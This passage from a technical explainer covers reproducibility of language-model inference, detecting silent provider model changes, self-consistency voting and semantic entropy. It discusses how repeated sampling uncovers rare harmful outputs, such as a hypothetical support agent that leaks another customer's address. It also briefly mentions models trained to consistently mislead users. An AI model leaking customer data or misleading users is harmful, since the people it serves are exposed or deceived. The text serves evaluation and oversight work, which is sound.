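The researchers then watched 189 endpoints (each a specific model at a specific provider) from 10 providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. None of the 37 were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

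No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. The researchers flagged a change only when the result was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed small changes. Access is a bigger obstacle, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Where log probabilities are available, an overseer can detect changes without bitwise determinism, as long as the noise has a stable distribution.

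### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Usually one program, built for speed, samples the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. The trainer then learns from answers produced by a slightly different model, which researchers call off-policy training.

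Thinking Machines Lab compared three runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. It measured the mismatch between the sampler's probabilities $p$ and the trainer's probabilities $q$ with the KL divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the two agree exactly.

In the first run, which had no correction, the reward collapsed partway through and the divergence spiked at about the same time. The second run used importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's influence by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. The divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. In the third run, the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit, so the divergence was zero and training went smoothly without any correction.

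Exact matching therefore prevented the collapse, but so did the correction, which doesn't need special kernels. With only one run of each kind, the experiment can't show which is more reliable. Training with exact matching still requires random sampling rather than greedy decoding, because common training methods compare several different answers to the same prompt.

### What a single answer conceals

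Suppose that, for one kind of complaint, the support agent reveals another customer's address in 2% of sampled replies. If the reply goes wrong only through a less probable token, the greedy reply is harmless, and a tester could repeat it a thousand times without seeing the leak. With $n$ independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.98^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

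so the tester needs 149 samples. Ten samples would give only an 18% chance, and fifty would give 64%. For any small probability $q$, the number needed for a 95% chance is about $3/q$.

Even 149 clean samples don't show that the behaviour never happens. If the true rate were 0.5%, a tester would get 149 clean samples 47% of the time. The tester should also give each request its own seed and use the deployed system's temperature, since the behaviour's rate depends on temperature.

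Repeated sampling finds behaviour that one answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test on 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 produced at least one harmful answer to significantly more requests than sampling once did.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* considers a system that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That gives one harmful output a day on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. A tester would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which is too many for most budgets. The paper therefore combines model steering with statistical methods for rare events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and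 colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a smaller set of queries. They estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour and find that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

A tester who tries thousands of differently worded complaints with greedy decoding will probably see some leaks, because the wording affects which token ranks first. But greedy testing can't show how often one particular complaint leads to a leak.

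Fixing the output also doesn't make it correct. Suppose a model asked about the laptop's return period answers 14 days with probability 40%, the correct 30 days with 35%, and 60 days with 25%, and that each answer is a single token. Sampling gives 35% of customers the right answer, while greedy decoding tells every customer 14 days. If the first two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would give everyone the right answer. A consistent mistake is easier to find and confirm, since one complaint is enough to expose it, but until then it affects every customer who asks.

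On average, greedy decoding seems to be a reasonable way to get a single answer. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that it beat the average sampled answer on most of its benchmarks, though not on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended replies. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) found that well-chosen sampling settings beat greedy decoding on one programming benchmark and, for some methods, on school mathematics. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), a programming test of 13 models, the two approaches scored 6.38 and 6.37, and the researchers chose greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce. Most of the models in these studies are older, and the differences depend on the task.

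### Four claims against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue much more strongly against deterministic inference, claiming that it encourages memorisation of benchmarks, suppresses emergent abilities, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and makes unsafe models look safe. The claim about safety is largely right, but the other three go well beyond what the experiments show.

Two problems affect all four. The main results compare one greedy answer with 8, 10 or 16 sampled ones, so the effect of randomness can't be separated from the effect of having more tries. It is also unclear how many of the numbers are measurements. One graph is labelled a "Placeholder" in its caption, the values in one table are described as "simulated", and the caption of the main safety table refers to "our simulations".

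To test the claim about memorisation, the researchers gave 17 models four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, in the original wording and in three altered versions. They divided the average accuracy on the altered versions by the accuracy on the original. For GPT-4o, this ratio was 0.87 to 0.93 with a majority vote over ten samples and 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding. At most, this shows that rewording reduces accuracy less with a majority vote than with greedy decoding. The researchers didn't train or tune any model against a benchmark, so the experiment can't show that deterministic evaluation encourages memorisation.

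The size of the gain is also puzzling. If the answer is a single token, such as A, B or C, greedy decoding picks the most probable one, and a vote over many samples converges on the same choice. A large gain would have to come from longer labels or from text the model writes before its label. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* found little difference between decoding settings on benchmarks with a restricted set of answers.

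The evidence on emergent abilities has a similar weakness. It shows accuracy rising with the number of samples, whereas emergence usually means that an ability appears abruptly as models grow. The models classified the sentiment and sarcasm of reviews and Reddit comments after seeing a few examples. A vote over 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models, but by only about 5 points on sentiment for LLaMA-3 70B, one of the strongest.

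In a second test, models wrote summaries to meet specified requirements, and the researchers kept the best of eight. LLaMA-3's success rate rose from 48% to 64%. However, the researchers chose each summary using the same scores they used to measure success, and one of those scores required a human-written reference summary, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The gain is therefore probably larger than an operator could achieve.

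For reasoning, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 16 sampled answers was correct, which raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score from 67% with greedy decoding to 82%. But one of the three datasets, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions, and tossing a coin 16 times per question would "solve" 99.998% of them. The figures also don't fit together well. The greedy answer was wrong on 33% of questions, and sampling reportedly found a correct answer for 31% of those, which would add about 10 points rather than 15. (Averaging over three datasets might explain part of the gap.) A wrong greedy answer still doesn't prove that the model can't produce a right one, but an operator needs some way to recognise the right answer to benefit from sampling.

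The safety claim rests on firmer ground, because the arithmetic of rare behaviour holds whatever the data show, and the repeated-sampling results in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* point the same way. Joshi and colleagues report how often harmful requests succeeded against seven models, four of which appear here:

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | Any of 8 samples harmful | Difference | Difference as share of 8-sample rate |
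|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

They conclude that stronger models have more hidden risk. Only the last column supports this, and it rises mainly because the greedy rate falls. From Mistral-7B onward, the eight-sample rate also falls, and the difference between the two rates stays at 25 to 27 points. If the numbers are real, the stronger models are safer by both measures, although a greedy test overstates the improvement.

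Testing each prompt with eight tries is fair when a user can keep pressing "regenerate". When each user sees one sampled reply, greedy testing can overestimate or underestimate how often a prompt produces harmful replies. For example, if the greedy reply is harmful, the prompt is counted as harmful 100% of the time, even if only 60% of sampled replies are harmful.

### Sampling with recorded seeds

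The tester looking for the 2% leak can also make each output exactly replayable. On a batch-invariant server, the tester records 149 seeds, runs the complaint once with each at the deployed temperature, and saves the outputs and the set-up details. If seed 87 produces the leak, an engineer can reproduce it by rerunning that seed alone. Without the seed, the engineer would need 50 new samples on average to see another leak.

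SGLang's documentation recommends using seeds to get "multiple diverse but reproducible responses". SGLang applies a seed set in a request even when deterministic mode is off, but exact replay also requires deterministic mode.

After a fix, replaying the recorded seeds is a good first check, but a fair estimate of the new leak rate requires new seeds. An engineer who keeps adjusting the prompt until all 149 recorded seeds pass may have found a wording that happens to work for those seeds.

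Replay is harder for agents that use tools. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library verl, limits exact reproducibility to single-turn runs. Tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the model server in a different order, and setting a seed for each request doesn't solve this. Customers of hosted APIs that don't accept seeds can save every output and compare rates, but they can't replay a run.

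| Purpose | Suitable settings |
|---|---|
| Replay an incident | Original temperature and seed, batch-invariant kernels, same hardware, recorded context and tool results |
| Check a software change that shouldn't affect answers | Greedy decoding or recorded seeds, with batch-invariant kernels; compare tokens |
| Compare two versions of a model | Many samples per prompt at the deployed temperature; compare rates |
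| Watch a hosted API for silent changes | Frequent one-token requests; compare average log probabilities |
| Train with reinforcement learning | Sampling, with importance weighting or an exact match between sampler and trainer |
| Look for a behaviour with probability $q$ | About $3/q$ samples at the deployed temperature, each with its own recorded seed |
| Give one routine answer | Greedy decoding where available, after checking accuracy on the task |

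## Sampling several answers and voting

Greedy decoding generates one answer to a question, while self-consistency samples several and returns the most common one. Self-consistency uses several times as much compute per question, but it also yields an agreement rate, which many operators treat as a measure of confidence. There is fairly good evidence that voting improves answers, at least on questions the model can usually solve, but much weaker evidence that agreement shows when an answer is right.

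### The procedure and its first results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample several completions independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each completion, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that appears most often.

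One example asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled completions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning steps.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most probable final answer. Suppose a model can start its solution in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to "40 miles" and the other two to "25 miles". Greedy decoding always starts the first way and produces "40 miles", while 60% of samples end in "25 miles".

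The researchers drew 40 samples per question. The table gives accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the school science questions in ARC-challenge.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | ARC-challenge, greedy | ARC-challenge, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 42.9% | 49.5% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 85.2% | 88.7% |
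| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 83.6% | 87.5% |

Accuracy levelled off quickly as they added samples, so they suggest starting with five or ten.

Giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability doesn't seem to help. With PaLM on GSM8K, a vote weighted by each completion's probability (adjusted for length) scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote.

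Models stronger than those of 2022 have less to gain from voting. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. Compared with each model's first answer, voting raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points for the six larger models, and by 3.9 and 4.9 points for the two small ones. For the smaller of these two, a 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

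Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are "deterministic and resistant to sampling-based correction". The GPT-5 counts don't fit that conclusion well, because voting corrected 18 of the model's 28 wrong first answers and turned no right answers wrong. But in a separate run with one answer per question, GPT-5 made only about 12 errors, against 10 for the vote. Its first answers in the voting test may therefore have been unusually poor, and the true benefit of voting could be much smaller than 18 questions. The test can't settle the matter because models already score 98% on it.

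Voting works even on hosted models that don't let users set the temperature, as long as they sample. The answers must be in a form that software can compare, such as numbers, letters or labels. Free text has to be grouped by meaning first.

### When a vote helps

Take a question with two possible answers, and let $q$ be the chance that one sample is right. With an odd number of samples $n$, the majority is right with probability

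$$P_n(q) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

For five samples and $q = 0.6$, the chances of three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. Voting therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to about 68%. By the same calculation, it lowers a 40% chance to about 32%.

| One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 15 | Vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
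| 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |

The formula assumes independent samples, which is reasonable when each run of the same prompt uses fresh random numbers. But $q$ is the chance of success on one question, while a benchmark score is an average over many questions. A model that averages 60% might have a 60% chance on every question, in which case a five-sample vote raises its score to 68%. Or it might always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting does not change its score.

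Taking two samples per question, on a set with known answers, can partly separate these cases. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves a test for two-option questions that a model gets right more often than not. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a vote over three samples must raise average accuracy.

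Suppose a team asks 500 questions twice each and finds 300 pairs with both answers right, 140 with one right and 60 with both wrong. Since 140 is more than twice 60, voting should help. Single-sample accuracy is 74%, and Liu's formulas give a three-sample vote an accuracy between 75.1% and 82.7%, ignoring sampling error in the counts. If the pairs with one right answer don't outnumber the pairs with none by more than two to one, voting may still help, but two samples per question aren't enough to guarantee it.

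With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers at 10% each. A five-sample vote, with ties broken at random, is then right about 60% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, the vote is right only 32% of the time, although a single sample is still right 40% of the time.

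More samples make the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast this happens. If the right answer is the most common, with probability $p_1$, the runner-up has probability $p_2$, and there are $m$ possible answers, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^n.$$

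In the example with six wrong answers, the large bracket equals 0.9, so with 40 samples the vote is wrong at most 9% of the time. If the runner-up had a probability of 35%, the bracket would be 0.998, and the bound would not be useful until $n$ reached the thousands. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the chance that the right one wins the vote also shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

Li and Long also counted how often a wrong answer won the vote when they drew nine samples for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This happened on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, the right answer never appeared, so no method of choosing among the nine samples could have found it. They cut off each sample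 at 1,024 tokens, which may have raised these figures.

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that adding samples can raise average accuracy and then lower it, because real workloads mix easy and hard questions. Suppose half of a set of two-option questions have $q = 0.85$ and the other half have $q = 0.4$. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 64.6% with three and 63.0% with nine. As samples increase further, accuracy approaches 50%, because the vote becomes almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half. A team that compared only one sample with three would see an improvement and might wrongly assume that nine would be better still.

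### Worse on most questions, better on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7, and Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

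| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on a question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on a question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose, for example, that a model answers ten questions. On six of them, it is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, so a large vote reduces its accuracy to about zero. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time, and the vote raises its accuracy to about 100%. Six questions lose 20 points each and four gain 40 each, so the average rises from 36% to 40%.

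The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the share of questions harmed largely reflects how hard the test was for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and when a wrong answer has a clear lead, voting removes the occasional lucky success. Llama scored barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Voting would probably hurt far fewer questions for a model that is right on 90% of them. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but couldn't test them properly on a hosted service within a small budget.

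Losing those lucky successes can matter for oversight even when the average improves. A customer who asks twice and gets two different answers has reason to be suspicious, but a voted answer is likely to be the same both times. The disagreement remains visible only if the system stores the individual samples, or at least the number of votes for each answer.

An operator would ideally vote only where voting helps. Someone who already knew the right answers could choose the best number of samples for each question and gain perhaps 10 to 14 points of accuracy over a single sample. Bahuguna tested a rule that doesn't need the answers: draw eight samples, return the most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting over 64 samples every time, and it used about a third fewer samples.

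High agreement was also a poor sign that an answer was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer samples agreed.

### Agreement as a confidence score

In the original paper, Wang and colleagues found that the agreement rate was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. An operator might go further and accept any answer on which, say, 80% of samples agree, but this works only if agreement also predicts correctness on the questions the system receives.

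Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples to test whether agreement among answers predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put GPQA Diamond and AIME questions to three models of the GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. For each of twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding computed the Spearman rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. This correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and approaches 1 when higher agreement reliably goes with right answers. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

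These correlations slightly understate how well agreement predicts correctness, because even a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones has a correlation below 1 with a right-or-wrong outcome. With half the answers right and no tied scores, the maximum is about 0.87. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the released data and reports AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. Agreement therefore predicts correctness better than guessing, but not by much at the lower end of that range.

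The results on GPQA show what an 80% threshold would have let through. Each entry is one participant's 50 samples on one question.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

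Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed most often, but 48% of its high-agreement entries were wrong. Accepting only those entries would have reduced its error rate by just four points, from 52%. An operator who sent difficult cases from the mini model to GPT-4.1, and trusted the results because the samples agreed, would have paid more without getting better answers.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer a frontier model. Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. With so few questions, these error rates could easily be off by ten points or more. Opus got only 58% of the questions right, which is low for a recent model, so the prompts or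 the answer key may have affected the result.

Wrong answers can agree this often without anything unusual in the sampling. Zhang and colleagues used other participants' runs to estimate how strongly a model favoured each wrong answer to a question, then simulated 50 independent draws from those estimates. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen in wrong runs. On AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, it reproduced 59% to 78%. Most of the agreement on GPQA is therefore what we would expect from a model that favours one wrong option, as in the voting calculations above.

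Some of a model's preference for an answer may be a preference for its letter. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders and drew 50 samples under each. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini settled on the same answer in every order for 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although D was correct 25% of the time in the original order. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with only 48 questions, but when a model's answer changes with the order of the options, high agreement among its samples can't come from knowledge alone.

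Ku found no such position bias in eight reasoning models on the law school questions, so the problem may depend on the model or on whether it reasons first. An operator with multiple-choice tasks can still shuffle the options before each sample and count votes by the content of the chosen option rather than its position. A preference for a position will then show up as disagreement among the samples.

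Ding's exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model version they used or when. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which would make correct answers look like confident errors. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions and a fixed prompt. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1 (0.89) than for the mini model (0.82), and both were right on 48% of the questions. The difference between the models in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to distinguish from chance.

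The finding that GPT-4.1's answers are more consistent but no more accurate seems sound. The 48% error rate applies to these questions and prompts, so an operator would have to measure the equivalent rate on their own cases, using checked answers.

### Stopping early when answers agree

Drawing 40 samples for every question is wasteful if the first few already agree. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed checking after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, their rule computes

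$$P(\text{leader is ahead}) = \frac{\int_{0.5}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

and stops when this exceeds 0.95. Here $\theta$ is the leader's true share of the votes that go to the top two answers, and the rule treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely beforehand.

If every answer so far is the same, the probability is $1 - 0.5^{v_1+1}$, where $v_1$ is the number of votes for the leading answer. This gives 0.938 after three samples and 0.969 after four, so the rule stops at four. If another answer has one vote, the leading answer needs six votes before the rule stops, or eight if the other answer has two. On 17 datasets and three models, the rule reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. With GPT-3.5, it used 10 samples per question, compared with 40 for the fixed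 method.

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) uses a simpler rule. It draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in one batch agree or when it reaches a maximum number of samples. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions reasoned in words and those written as programs, and can stop when the two kinds agree. It also runs the rule from Aggarwal and colleagues, in case one kind of solution suits the problem much better.

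The 0.95 threshold is not a guarantee, partly because the rule can stop after any sample. If two answers are equally likely, the first four samples agree 12.5% of the time by chance. Strict guarantees require many samples. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't stop before the 53rd sample at the 5% error level, even if every answer is the same, so with a budget of 20 samples it never stops early. *CITE* (2026) also offers a guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops. Both methods certify only that an answer is the model's most common one, which may still be wrong. *BARS* (2026) works within a fixed budget and can return no winner, which an operator could treat as a reason to escalate.

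All these rules save the most samples on questions where the model is consistent, including those it consistently gets wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, its first four samples will all contain that answer 81% of the time, and the rule from Aggarwal and colleagues will stop there. Ding simulated early stopping on the stored samples from the audit and needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50. The vote's error rate was 60.3% either way. Agreement among the samples predicted correctness poorly, but it was a good guide to when more samples would be wasted.

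Early stopping also makes agreement rates hard to compare. Four identical answers give a rate of 100%, but an answer the model gives 80% of the time will appear in all four samples 41% of the time. If the operator set the escalation threshold using 50 samples per question, four matching answers shouldn't count as passing it. Requiring ten samples before using the rate would reduce the chance of such a misleading 100% from 41% to 11%, but early stopping would then save fewer samples.

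Teams usually choose the stopping rule, the number of samples and the prompt by trying many combinations on the same labelled questions, which makes the chosen combination look better than it is. Li and Long compared 25 combinations for GPT-4.1 mini on 150 GSM8K questions and computed a standard 95% upper limit for the error rate of the best one. On the remaining questions, its error rate exceeded that limit in 22.5% of trials, rather than the expected 5% or so. Testing the chosen combination on labelled questions not used to choose it avoids the problem.

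## Measuring disagreement in meaning

Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences. If a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, the samples might include "30 days", "You have thirty days to send it back" and "a month". A program that compares strings would count these as three different answers, even though they agree.

Counting shared words doesn't fix this. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 60 days to return it" share six of their seven words but give the customer different deadlines.

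Token probabilities have a similar weakness. A model that almost always gives the same fact may word it in twenty ways, each with a low probability. The entropy of those probabilities, called naive entropy, is high even though the meaning barely changes. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reports the main test of the method.

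### Grouping answers by meaning

The procedure starts by sampling several answers to one question from one model, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, excluding very unlikely tokens. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer, which they used to judge whether the model was right.

The software then sorts the ten answers into clusters using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same cluster only if each entails the other. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the year alone doesn't entail the exact date, so the two answers go into different clusters.

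A second language model judges entailment. Its input includes the question, because an answer like "30 days" is not a complete claim without it. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. If none matches, the answer starts a new cluster. Ten answers with the same meaning require 9 comparisons, and ten that all differ in meaning require 45. Each comparison involves two entailment checks.

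### Computing the entropy

A cluster's probability is the total probability of all the texts in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is an answer and $c$ is a cluster. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the software uses only the sampled ones and rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1.

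Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.12. They therefore average the log probabilities of the tokens, which for this answer corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token. They note that the adjustment has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

Suppose three sampled answers have adjusted values of 0.60 ("30 days"), 0.40 ("a month") and 0.25 ("14 days"). Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a probability of 0.80. The third forms a cluster with a probability of 0.20. The entropy over the two clusters is 0.50.

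Many hosted models don't return token probabilities. The discrete version of semantic entropy then uses each cluster's share of the samples instead. Suppose six of ten answers mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and one means 60 days. The score is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90.$$

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 if all ten answers share one meaning and 2.30 if each answer has a different meaning.

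Unlike the agreement rate, semantic entropy depends on how the minority answers are split. If the other four answers had all been 14 days, the entropy would fall to 0.67. If they had been four different wrong answers, it would rise to 1.23. The agreement rate would be 60% in both cases.

### When the clustering goes wrong

One error by the entailment model can change the score a good deal. If two of the six matching answers say "a month" and the model fails to treat that as equivalent to 30 days, those two are counted as disagreeing with the other four. If it wrongly treats 14 days and 30 days as equivalent, the score misses a real disagreement.

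| How the software groups the same ten answers | Cluster sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Splits "a month" from "30 days" | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Merges "14 days" with "30 days" | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

With an escalation threshold of 1.0, the split would send a person a case that correct clustering would not. With a threshold of 0.5, the merger would keep a real disagreement from being escalated.

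Farquhar and colleagues report a failure of this kind. They asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The software put the two kinds of answer in separate clusters and flagged the question, although the answer was right. If seven of ten answers gave the date and three the year, the entropy would be 0.61, instead of 0 if all ten were in a single cluster.

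No general rule determines how fine distinctions in meaning should be. The exact day hardly matters in a trivia quiz, but the difference between "30 days from purchase" and "30 days from delivery" could determine whether a customer gets a refund. An operator could check by hand whether the software groups a hundred pairs of answers from real traffic as staff would.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, their term for errors that vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

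The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biology and medicine (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). They used 400 test questions from each dataset and asked the models for one-sentence answers. GPT-4 graded these against reference answers, and they checked its grading against human judgement.

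The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the likeliest one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of ten answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

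Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about four times in five. The discrete version did about as well. Semantic entropy needs no training, while embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

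The comparison with naive entropy is the most informative because both methods start from the same ten answers, so the gain of 0.10 comes from grouping those answers by meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations were a principal category of error, because a method built to catch them beat a classifier that could in principle learn to detect any kind of error. That is plausible for the models they tested, but newer models have since surpassed all of them. The researchers also left out the reference passages that come with some of the datasets, to make the questions harder and induce more confabulations. A support agent with the returns policy in its prompt has a text to refer to, so its errors may be of a different kind.

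The method's main limit, as the paper states, is that it does not address cases in which training has made a model consistently wrong, whether through false data, faulty reasoning or an objective that rewards misleading the user. If the model repeats the same error every time, all the samples fall into one cluster and the score is 0.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Comparing longer texts takes another step, because two texts can fail to entail each other without disagreeing. If a model writes a person's biography twice, for example, one version may describe the person's family and the other their career.

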